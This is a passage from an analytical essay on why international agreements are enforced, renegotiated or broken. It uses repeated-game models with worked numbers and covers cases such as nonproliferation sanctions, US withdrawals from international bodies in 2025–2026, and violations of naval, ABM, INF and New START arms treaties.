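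In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that American sanctions have seldom stopped existing nuclear weapons programmes but have deterred other states from starting them. After American threats became credible in the late 1970s, states with close ties to the United States mostly avoided such programmes. The states that pursued them anyway were less vulnerable to sanctions, which made sanctions look less effective than they were. If Miller is right, a dominant state's power to punish depends heavily on how much the target needs that state. North Korea, for example, needed little from the United States, which failed to stop its programme.

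Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that widespread nonproliferation required the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly coerce some states. Each had seen new nuclear powers disrupt its own alliance. Cooperation let them share the burden of enforcement and kept either from taking advantage of the other. If the United States had restrained its allies while the Soviet Union let its own acquire nuclear weapons, the United States would have ended up worse off.

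The superpowers could keep up this pressure only because most states complied voluntarily. If each state takes the same effort to press, pressing thirty takes ten times as much as pressing three. Coe and Vaynman think most states accepted the treaty as part of a bargain. They tested this theory with data on how the superpowers reacted to states that did not join or comply, and they conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

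The history therefore supports the claim that powerful states can enforce a security agreement, but not that enforcement requires a single dominant state. The two main enforcers were rivals, and neither alone could have imposed the treaty on the other's allies.

Enforcement was also selective. The introduction to *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017) describes how the United States tried to prevent Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons. When they went ahead anyway, it urged them to conceal the weapons and not to test them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown said it would set aside its objections to the Pakistani programme "for the time being".

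The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the forum's reviewers, concludes that broader Cold War strategy took priority over nonproliferation when the two conflicted. A hegemon may therefore have the power to punish a violator but decide that it needs the violator more than it needs to enforce the agreement. Nuti also thinks that Coe and Vaynman pay too little attention to the Soviet Union's fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other's weapons.

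### Who punishes the dominant state

A dominant state may also break the rules itself. Under the Bretton Woods monetary system, agreed in 1944, the United States promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price. Keohane notes that for some years it accepted limits on its freedom of action. On 15 August 1971 it unilaterally broke the arrangement and imposed a temporary 10% surcharge on imports. Other governments did not punish it, and that December they agreed to new exchange rates that made American exports cheaper.

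The agreement did allow a penalty against a powerful economy. If a country with a large trade surplus failed to supply enough of its currency to the International Monetary Fund, the Fund could authorise other members to discriminate against its exports. The Fund never used this power, even when dollars were scarce after the war.

The repeated game helps explain why a dominant state is hard to deter. With the earlier payoffs, retaliation deters a state if its discount factor is at least 0.5. Suppose a hegemon depends less on cooperation and would still receive 2.5, instead of 1, after cooperation broke down. The required discount factor then rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5), or 0.8. Retaliating against a hegemon is also likely to hurt other states more, because they depend on its market or its army. The EU could credibly threaten the United States over steel in 2003 partly because its own market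 was large, but few other governments have that advantage.

The political scientist John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a hegemon can solve part of this problem by limiting its own power. In his account, a state that has just won a major war knows its advantage may not last, so it accepts such limits and gives weaker states a say in joint institutions. In return, they accept rules that favour it and may keep favouring it after it declines. The weaker states gain some assurance that the hegemon will neither dominate nor abandon them. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make such promises more credibly because outsiders can observe and influence their decisions.

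His answer works only if the hegemon loses something by leaving the institutions. Once other states have organised their trade and defence around an institution, replacing it may be hard for everyone. A hegemon that leaves may lose influence over the rules and find that others trust its next promise less. These losses are real, but how much they matter depends on how its leaders judge them. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and it has kept the WTO's Appellate Body from working. The institutions it had helped to build did not prevent it from acting in either case.

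### What the United States left in 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization and from the Paris Agreement on climate change. An order of 4 February ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Presidential memoranda withdraws the US from international organizations*. The order also required the Secretary of State to review all other international organisations and treaties to which the United States belonged.

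That review led Trump to order the United States, on 7 January 2026, to withdraw from 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026).

| Area | Examples from the list of January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Climate and environment | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
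| Law | International Law Commission, Venice Commission |
| Security | UN Register of Conventional Arms, Global Counterterrorism Forum, an agreement against piracy in Asia |
| Trade and commodities | UN Conference on Trade and Development, International Cotton Advisory Committee |

An order to withdraw does not always end membership at once. For UN bodies, Trump defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. A party can leave the climate convention only a year after giving formal notice, so the United States could not leave before January 2027. *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), a Verfassungsblog commentary published three days after the order, suggests that the practical effect is hard to measure because the United States had already disengaged from at least some of these bodies.

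The withdrawals are evidence against any version of the theory that relies on power alone. The United States was about as powerful in January 2026 as it had been two years earlier, so a change in its relative power cannot explain the timing. Kindleberger's explanation fits better, because he also required the dominant state to be willing to lead. The memorandum's only stated reason is that membership was contrary to American interests, with no separate reason for each body, so it cannot show whether the disadvantages had come to outweigh the benefits or the new government valued the benefits less.

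The orders also suggest that the self-restraint Ikenberry describes can be weak. A president could use one document to direct the government to leave dozens of bodies, although some exits may take longer or face legal limits. But many of the listed bodies mainly do research, give advice or hold discussions, so leaving them is weak evidence of whether the United States would still punish violations of a major security or trade agreement. The January list does not include the WTO, NATO or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

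The withdrawals also do not yet show whether Keohane is right that regimes can outlast a hegemon's support. Better evidence will be whether the remaining members replace the lost American money and continue to comply. For the climate convention, the evidence will be what other large emitters do after the United States leaves, especially if they could save money by doing less.

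## Why agreements last or break when power shifts

Keohane argued that states may keep a regime after the power that supported it has declined. Whether they do depends partly on how well its terms suit the states that have since grown stronger. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, assume that states join and stay in institutions because they benefit over the long run, and leave when they stop benefiting. On this view, an agreement lasts if its terms can adapt to changes in its members' power and circumstances.

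### Terms that no longer match the parties' power

Institutions usually change more slowly than power does. Koremenos and colleagues point out that Japan and Germany still play modest roles in the United Nations because they have been unable to reverse the 1944–45 decision that kept them off the Security Council. Neither has left the UN, however, so a mismatch between power and terms does not always break an agreement. A state may resent the terms and still prefer them to no agreement.

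The repeated game shows when a mismatch becomes dangerous. In the arms example, each state receives 3 per period under the agreement and 1 without it. Suppose A grows stronger and could now get 2.8 without the agreement, while the payoff from cheating stays at 5. The discount factor needed to deter A from cheating rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, so if A has δ = 0.9, it would have complied before but will now cheat. If A could get more than 3 without the agreement, no discount factor would keep it in the agreement.

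New terms can solve the problem. If the states agree to give A 3.5 and B 2.5, the required δ is about 0.68 for A and 0.63 for B, and both will comply again. B gives up 0.5 per period but would get only 1 if the agreement collapsed. But A has an incentive to demand new terms even when it does not need them, and B may not be able to tell whether it does.

### Agreements that expire or bend

States can plan for shifts in power by giving an agreement an end date, after which they have to negotiate a new one. Koremenos found in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) that the typical agreement in a random sample has a limited duration. More than 80% of the economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. It is surprising that end dates are so common if states make their promises credible by restricting their own future choices.

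The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows why states might limit how long an agreement lasts when they expect power to shift. The agreement set export quotas, which also determined voting weights. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. They could accept the quotas because the agreement would expire and they would then renegotiate it.

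Koremenos's model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* gives a more general reason. The less certain states are about how an agreement will divide the gains, the more they benefit from a short agreement that they can revise after some experience with it. Random variation in the results makes renegotiation less useful, because states find it harder to tell what the agreement caused. Her later paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), tested a random sample of agreements and found that limited duration became more common with uncertainty and risk aversion, and less common the more burdensome it was. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the existing legal and institutional setting also affects duration.

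Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that states also renegotiate bilateral investment treaties when they learn new information about the legal and political consequences of their commitments. These studies mostly explain why states choose or revise flexible agreements. They provide less evidence that flexibility makes agreements last, since states may choose it for problems that were easier or harder to begin with.

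An escape clause lets a member suspend some of its obligations for a time without breaking the agreement. Almost all trade agreements have one, according to Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. They explain these clauses by governments' uncertainty about future demands for protection, which is much the same explanation Downs gives for the GATT's mild penalties. A country must also give something up to use the clause. Under the GATT, for example, it had to compensate the affected exporters or accept equivalent retaliation.

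The price must be neither too low nor too high. With the payoffs of the repeated game and δ = 0.9, a state that cheats in an ordinary period gains 2 at once and loses 18 in future cooperation. Suppose that a crisis, rare enough to ignore in valuing the future, raises the immediate gain to 25. Without an escape clause, the state will cheat and end the agreement. A clause with a penalty of 5 avoids this:

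- In an ordinary period the penalty exceeds the gain of 2, so the state complies.
- In a crisis the state pays 5, takes the gain and returns to the agreement.

If the penalty were 1, the state would use the clause in every period, but if it were 20, the state would break the agreement and lose 18 rather than use the clause.

Flexibility has disadvantages too. Members may interpret an escape clause more broadly than intended, and a renegotiation gives each member a chance to hold out for a larger share. Both problems get worse as membership grows. Koremenos and colleagues note that commodity agreements among about forty countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the seven G7 countries.

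Rosendorff and Milner observe that the SALT agreements on nuclear arms had no escape clause. A likely reason is that missiles a country builds during a permitted exception remain afterward, and may change how its rival can respond to the next violation. In trade, a country that raises a tariff in a bad year can lower it again, and its trading partners are as able to retaliate as before.

### Groups at home with a stake in the agreement

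Domestic groups can also help an agreement survive. A company that has built a factory to serve a foreign market has reason to lobby against its government leaving the trade agreement that opened that market. The chemical companies that sold substitutes under the Montreal Protocol had a similar interest in keeping it. But agreements also create opponents, such as firms that lose customers to imports, and a shift in the economy can strengthen either side.

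Elections add another risk, because a government may lose office and its successor may not honour the agreement. Buisseret and Bernhardt study negotiations under this risk in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, with examples including the Paris Agreement and the nuclear deal with Iran. A government that expects to lose may want terms that its successor would find hard to abandon, and its foreign partner has to consider what the successor would accept.

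Penalties can help governments resist such pressure at home. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, expects states to include penalties when domestic politics makes their promises unreliable. In her sample of 234 agreements, 77 (33%) provide for punishment. The share is 46% among economic agreements but only 17% among security agreements. Six of the 234 provide assistance with compliance, which is few if assistance is as important as the managerial school believes.

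The low figure for security agreements does not necessarily mean that states expect no punishment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no formal punishment provisions, although its members have strong incentives to cheat. Koremenos argues that states may deliberately leave such provisions out while understanding that punishment is possible. The argument is plausible, given how the superpowers pressed their allies not to build nuclear weapons, but it also makes it harder to find a treaty that would count against the enforcement thesis.

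### Why a longer future can make a deal harder to reach

In the repeated game, states that care more about the future are easier to hold to an agreement, but Fearon argues that they may take longer to reach one. In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then play a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma in which either can cheat on the deal.

Both states prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which deal is better. The bargaining stage is a war of attrition, in which each state holds out until one accepts the deal it likes less. Neither gets the benefits of cooperation while they wait. If both expect that neither deal would be enforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously.

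Suppose that both deals are enforceable. A state that cares little about the future gains little by holding out, because it discounts the years in which it would enjoy the better terms. For a patient state, the better terms are worth more and a year's delay matters less, so it holds out longer. If neither side gives in immediately, the average delay is

(x−y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x−y)]).

Here x and y are the first state's payoffs from its better and worse deals, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without cooperation. The discount rate r measures impatience, so a low r corresponds to a δ close to 1. As r approaches 0, the average delay grows without limit.

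In Fearon's numerical example, the better deal is worth 1 per year, the worse one 0, and each state loses 5 per year without a deal. At a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year, and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. These figures are for the slowest of the model's equilibria.

The same model gives the longest detection lag at which retaliation still deters cheating. A state that receives z from the deal, a from cheating while the other side complies, and −c once cooperation ends will comply if the lag is no longer than ln[(a+c)/(a−z)]/r. The table applies both formulas to Fearon's numbers, with an invented value of 2 per year for a. The last column is for the state with the worse deal, which is more tempted to cheat.

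| Discount rate per year | Average delay before agreement | Longest detection lag that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 6.3 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 12.5 years |
| 5% | 2 years | 25 years |
| 2% | 5 years | 63 years |

More patient states can thus tolerate much slower detection, but they also spend longer without an agreement. Fearon considers a state more powerful on an issue if it loses less without cooperation. Such a state can hold out longer in bargaining and is less willing to comply with a deal that favours the other side. If the state with the worse deal lost only 0.5 per year without cooperation, instead of 5, the longest tolerable detection lag at a 10% discount rate would fall from 12.5 years to about 2.2.

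The results depend on the assumption that only two deals are possible. Fearon acknowledges that real negotiators can usually agree on something in between, and that theory gives no clear prediction about delay when they can. But if neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal, each may still hold out to show that it can wait.

His argument implies that states should agree faster on short-term agreements, because these leave less to fight over. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested this on a random sample of agreements and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date and other short-term agreements. However, states may choose end dates for simpler matters, which would take less time to negotiate anyway.

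Flexible design may therefore avoid some of the delay. Koremenos and colleagues cite a model in which a series of short agreements preserves the threat of future retaliation while making each negotiation less important. Rosendorff and Milner similarly argue that a state with an escape clause, which lets it suspend an obligation later, has less reason to fight over that obligation now. When more than two parties are negotiating, the fear of exclusion can also speed up agreement. France and Germany used that fear to press Britain in negotiations over the Single European Act, a 1980s treaty on the common European market, by hinting that they might go ahead without Britain.

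### The early Cold War as a contest of endurance

Fearon's main example is the failure of the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their arms race in the 1950s. Both expected to deal with each other for a long time, so by the logic of the simple repeated game they should have looked for ways to cooperate. Verification was one obstacle. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections because it expected the United States to use them for spying, and American governments argued that disarmament was unenforceable without inspections.

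But Fearon doubts that verification was the main obstacle. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that "the Soviet Bloc economy cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He thought America's greater military potential gave it bargaining power that it should not give up without getting enough in return. On Fearon's reading, Dulles knew that the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to give in first.

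The political scientist Matthew Evangelista interprets the same period differently, concluding that most American officials preferred an unrestricted arms race to any agreement they could realistically reach. If so, the two sides had no shared gain to bargain over. Fearon replies that this may be true of the arms talks but not of the Cold War as a whole, in which Dulles expected to get better terms by waiting. The memo supports Fearon, but one official's reasoning cannot show why both governments failed to agree.

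Later negotiations fit the model better. By 1963 the two governments had spent six years arguing about inspections for a ban on all nuclear tests. They then settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor without inspectors on the other's territory. If one side resumed atmospheric testing, the other could easily detect it and do the same. Reconnaissance satellites let each side verify limits on missiles and missile defences too. The main disputes in the SALT I talks were then about which missiles to count and how many missile defence systems each side could have.

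Leaders' concern for the future is hard to measure, so Fearon compares types of agreement by how long states expect them to last. Border disputes and civil wars, in which a settlement may be permanent, often last for years, while governments agree quickly to intervene together in currency markets. The comparison fits his theory, but he does not claim to have tested it fully, and the cases differ in many other ways, including how much is at stake.

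### Promises that a stronger state would not keep

Renegotiation helps if each side can trust the new terms. A rising state may offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will have the power and a motive to demand better terms for itself. Scholars call this a commitment problem. It can lead to war even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is and both would prefer a lasting compromise.

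Fearon set out this explanation of war in an earlier article, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A declining state may attack while it still can because it expects a worse peace later, even if it does not expect the rising state to attack it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two states share benefits worth 10 per period. The winner of a war would take all of them, but fighting would leave each side worse off by the equivalent of 1 per period forever. One state is declining, and would have a 70% chance of winning today but only a 30% chance from the next period on. By fighting now, it can expect 7 − 1 = 6 per period.

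If the declining state waits, the rising state will later be able to get an expected 6 by fighting, so it will leave the declining state at most 4. Even if the rising state gives up all 10 today, a declining state with δ = 0.9 will average only 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so it prefers war. Both states would do better than fighting now if they permanently divided the 10 into 6.5 for the declining state and 3.5 for the rising state, but the rising state would not keep to that division once it had grown stronger.

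Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several explanations of war rest on this same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. If the declining state's chance of winning in the example fell only to 66%, it could secure at least 5.6 per period later. Receiving all 10 today would then bring its average to 6.04, just enough to make peace worthwhile. States may therefore preserve an agreement by slowing a shift in power, even if they cannot prevent it.

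An agreement can also cause the shift in power. Fearon interprets realists' fear that a partner will gain more from an agreement as a fear of such a shift. This fear prevents cooperation only if the states cannot credibly promise not to exploit their future strength and cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance of power between them. He notes that realists have not explained when states would be unable to divide the benefits in this way.

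### Whether power transitions lead to war

In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced power transition theory, which is also about rising states. He argued that war is more likely when rival groups of states are about equally strong, and that peace is safest when the states satisfied with the existing order are clearly stronger than the dissatisfied ones. He saw the greatest danger when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with or overtakes the dominant state.

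Organski expected the challenger to start the war, whereas the commitment problem gives the declining state a reason to attack first. The two theories also suggest different policies. If dissatisfaction causes the war, the dominant state should offer the challenger a better place in existing agreements. But a dominant state that fears decline may refuse such concessions because they would make the challenger stronger.

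The historical evidence for power transition theory is disputed. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino object that its supporters have seldom used historical cases to show that leaders went to war for the reasons the theory gives. Xinru Ma and David Kang found that nearly all the cases its supporters study are European and date from after the 1820s, most often the rivalry between Britain and Germany. Michael Beckley argues that rising powers have often become aggressive when they realised they would not catch up. A power transition alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular agreement will fail.

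### When cheating can end the power to punish

In the examples of rising states so far, power shifts whether or not anyone cheats, but sometimes the violation itself causes the shift. In Fearon's example of a peace settlement after a civil war, the faction that controls the government may, with a single violation, eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently, so that they cannot retaliate. Koremenos and colleagues argue that in arms control, if a first strike could paralyse the other side, enforcement would be a bigger problem than any dispute about how many weapons each side may have.

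The repeated game can include this possibility. The extension below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result or an estimate for any real weapon. A decisive lead is an advantage so large that the other state can no longer punish its holder. Two new letters describe it:

- w is the chance that one period of cheating produces a decisive lead.
- W is what the state with that lead receives in every later period.

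The other payoffs stay the same: T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. A state that cheats for one period gains T−R immediately. With probability w it then obtains the lead and gains W−R in every later period. If it does not obtain the lead, inspectors catch it with probability q, and it loses R−P in every later period. If neither happens, the agreement continues as before. In averages per period, the threat of retaliation deters cheating if

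(1−δ)(T−R) + δw(W−R) ≤ δ(1−w)q(R−P).

The left side is what the state can expect to gain by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to lose. As δ approaches 1, the immediate gain no longer matters and the condition becomes

w(W−R) ≤ (1−w)q(R−P).

With W = 10 and certain detection, this becomes 7w ≤ 2(1−w), so w is at most 2/9, or about 22%. If inspectors have only a 50% chance of catching the cheater, w is at most 12.5%. The next table shows the highest chance of a decisive lead at which retaliation still deters.

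| Value of the lead (W) | q = 1, δ = 0.9 | q = 1, δ close to 1 | q = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | q = 0.5, δ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 22.2% | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| 30 | 6.1% | 6.9% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Patience helps only a little here because the gain from cheating, which is brief in the basic game, may last as long as the possible loss. A state that cares more about the future gives more weight to both, and above the limits in the table, no amount of patience will make it comply. This would matter for an AI agreement if a state could gain a decisive lead by secretly developing more capable systems.

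Heavier penalties help more, if others can still impose them. With W = 10 and certain detection, sanctions that lower P from 1 to −1 raise the limit from 22% to about 36%. Penalties have no effect if the cheater gains the lead first, because by definition nobody can then punish it.

The limits also depend on the assumption that a cheating state has the same chance of gaining a lead in each period, however long it has been cheating. A state that gains nothing by cheating for one period therefore gains nothing by cheating for several. If secret work accumulates, a long violation may benefit a state even when a short one does not. Two further assumptions are that the lead lasts forever and that its holder knows in advance what it will be worth. A cautious government that doubted either assumption would be easier to deter.

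The game also assumes that neither state gains a lead in the open arms race that follows a breakdown. If the race instead soon left the winner with 10 per period and the loser with −10, and each state had an equal chance of winning, its average value to each state would be 0 instead of 1. The limit for W = 10 with certain detection would then rise to 30%. Fear of losing an open race can thus help deter secret cheating, but a state that expected to win would have less reason to comply.

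More frequent inspections can offset some of the danger. Suppose a year of cheating brings a 30% chance of a decisive lead worth 10. Yearly inspections will not deter a patient state, even if they always catch it, because 30% is above the limit of 22%. If inspectors come every six months and the other side responds at once, the cheater has only about a 16% chance of gaining the lead before each inspection, so the threat deters it. But if each inspection has only a 50% chance of finding the violation, the limit falls to 12.5% and the state will cheat.

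## What happened when arms agreements were violated

States seldom agree to limit their weapons. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her broad count includes peace treaties that disarmed the loser. The small number needs an explanation, because arming is expensive and two rivals that made matching cuts could save money without changing the balance between them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, or about 2.2% of its output.

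### Monitoring that exposes a state to attack

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare because inspections can endanger the state being inspected. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. They consider this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can allow inspections.

In their model, state B could arm in secret and state A tries to find out whether it has. The letters here are simplified:

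- p is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds.
- q is the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- k is what the attempt costs B.
- G is what B gains from the new weapons, compared with being punished.
- S is what the two sides save by having a deal, which is the most that A can offer B for complying.

B can be trusted not to cheat if

δ[p + q(1−p)]S ≥ δpG − k.

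The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. B loses the benefits of the deal if A catches it, and also if it succeeds, because A then learns about the new weapons. The faster B can arm and the more the weapons would change the balance, the better the monitoring has to be.

If A can't tell from its spies and satellites whether B is complying, B can admit inspectors. But inspectors may also learn where B's bases are weak or who guards its leader, which would help A in a war. If they would learn so much that A would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal, B will refuse to let them in. A deal is possible only if some level of openness would both reassure A and keep B safe. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

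The model implies that if monitoring were perfect and revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. Cheating would put them where they would have been without a deal, and both would have saved money until then. This assumes that A stays as ready to respond under a deal as it would have been without one. A government that uses an agreement to run down its own forces and factories will respond more slowly, so enforcement capacity still matters for such a government.

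Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq, which had to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons after losing the Gulf War in 1991. It had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The Americans still had some reason for distrust, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

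Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers quickly, and only inspectors could have detected the change. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

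During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, once satellites could count missile silos. The INF Treaty covered missiles that moved on vehicles, so satellites were not enough to verify compliance. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at one Soviet missile factory, with a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

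The archives show convincingly that governments worried about the trade-off. They are weaker evidence that it decided the outcome, since rivals that would gain from an arms race can also use secrecy as an excuse. Vaynman's book adds political upheaval inside a rival state as a second influence. A government that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign an agreement, but a change in the rival's leadership may create enough doubt to make a closely monitored agreement worth the risk. In 1987, for example, Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and that December the two governments signed the INF Treaty, which included unusually intrusive inspections.

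### Iklé's question

In "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that inspections alone deter nobody, because a violator also considers whether it can discourage, get around or absorb the response. His 1960 study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguished four possible consequences of a violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

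Iklé expected little from world opinion, since people soon forget. He also thought the injured country might prefer to protect a more promising policy than to react to a violation that had already succeeded. He was sceptical even of restoring the military balance. Roberts (2001) recalls in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* that Iklé described the cheater's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since the cheater gains an advantage if the other side never finds out, and otherwise the two are only back in open competition.

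In the repeated game, the violator loses only R−P from restoration, which is small for a state that expects to do well in open competition. Iklé therefore wanted the injured state to show that it was prepared to go beyond restoration by spending more on defence and accepting the risk of a faster arms race.

Later violations suggest when his pessimism was justified. Rivals of roughly equal strength could answer a breach by building the same weapons. A much stronger state gained little by building more weapons in response to a weaker state's breach, so it had to consider sanctions or force.

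### Japan leaves the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers. Britain and the United States could each have five tons of battleships for every three Japan had, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on smaller warships.

Japan built some cruisers that were heavier than the rules allowed, but it ended the limits by leaving the Washington treaty, which allowed withdrawal on two years' notice. It gave notice in December 1934 and was free to build as it liked from January 1937. That November it began the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, and hid the work so well that American intelligence seriously underestimated the ship. Coe and Vaynman are right that outsiders could tell whether a country was building battleships, but the *Yamato* shows that a determined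 government could conceal how powerful one would be.

The United States had more than enough industry to outbuild Japan, but it had not built all the ships the treaties allowed, and Congress did not approve a fleet larger than treaty size until May 1938. In July 1940 it approved a further expansion of about 70%. Most of those ships would not be ready until 1943 or later, and Japanese naval leaders argued in 1941 that Japan should fight before they arrived. The American response was large enough to restore the balance, but because it came late, it created another commitment problem, in which Japan expected to decline and so had a reason to attack first.

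### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In mid-1983, American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation.

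The United States could have built a forbidden radar of its own, but it did not need one, and the Soviet radar threatened it very little. It kept protesting instead. In 1987 the Soviet Union let American congressmen visit the site and then halted construction. It offered to dismantle the radar in exchange for concessions on American radars in Greenland and Britain, but the United States refused. The United States also said it would not conclude the START treaty on long-range weapons until the matter was settled.

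In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed unconditionally to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar had violated the ABM Treaty. The breach had continued for six years after its discovery. The threat to hold back START probably helped, because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted that treaty, but his predecessors had resisted similar protests. The change of leadership and the prospect of a valuable agreement seem to have mattered more than any harm the United States inflicted. The ABM Treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew so that it could build missile defences. It did not accuse Russia of a breach.

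### The INF Treaty and New START run out

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Their right to inspect each other lasted only until 2001. American officials later said that in the years that followed, Russia disguised a new missile by testing it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile meant for ships, and over short distances from a mobile launcher. Neither test proved a violation by itself. The United States raised its suspicions with Russia in 2013 and made them public in 2014.

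During the nearly six years of fruitless talks, Russia began deploying the missile, and the United States imposed only minor penalties, such as restrictions on two Russian companies in 2017. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned. It could therefore match Russia's technology quickly, but it did not send a launcher for such missiles abroad until 2024, when it sent one to the Philippines. Matching Russia freed the United States from a ban that Russia was not observing, but gave Russia no strong reason to return to the treaty.

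New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. By the time it expired, the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). They also inspected each other's bases until the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted the visits in 2020. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia publicly refused to let the inspections resume, so detection was not a problem. The American countermeasures already described, which began in March 2023, did not persuade Russia to allow inspections again.

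The United States had arguably given up some leverage earlier. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that when New START was about to expire in 2021, some experts wanted a short extension conditional on talks about weapons the treaty didn't cover. The Biden administration agreed to the full five-year extension without conditions.

New START could not be extended again. Vladimir Putin offered to keep its main limits for another year, but President Trump gave no formal answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Reuters, *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*). Lewis and Stein mention a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). After those six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point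 in further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia are believed to have more than 5,000 each (AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

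### Germany from Versailles to the Rhineland

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. It also barred German troops from the Rhineland, the region along Germany's western border. Allied inspectors worked in the country until early 1927, and Germany could hardly refuse them because it had lost the war. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought this supervision was effective.

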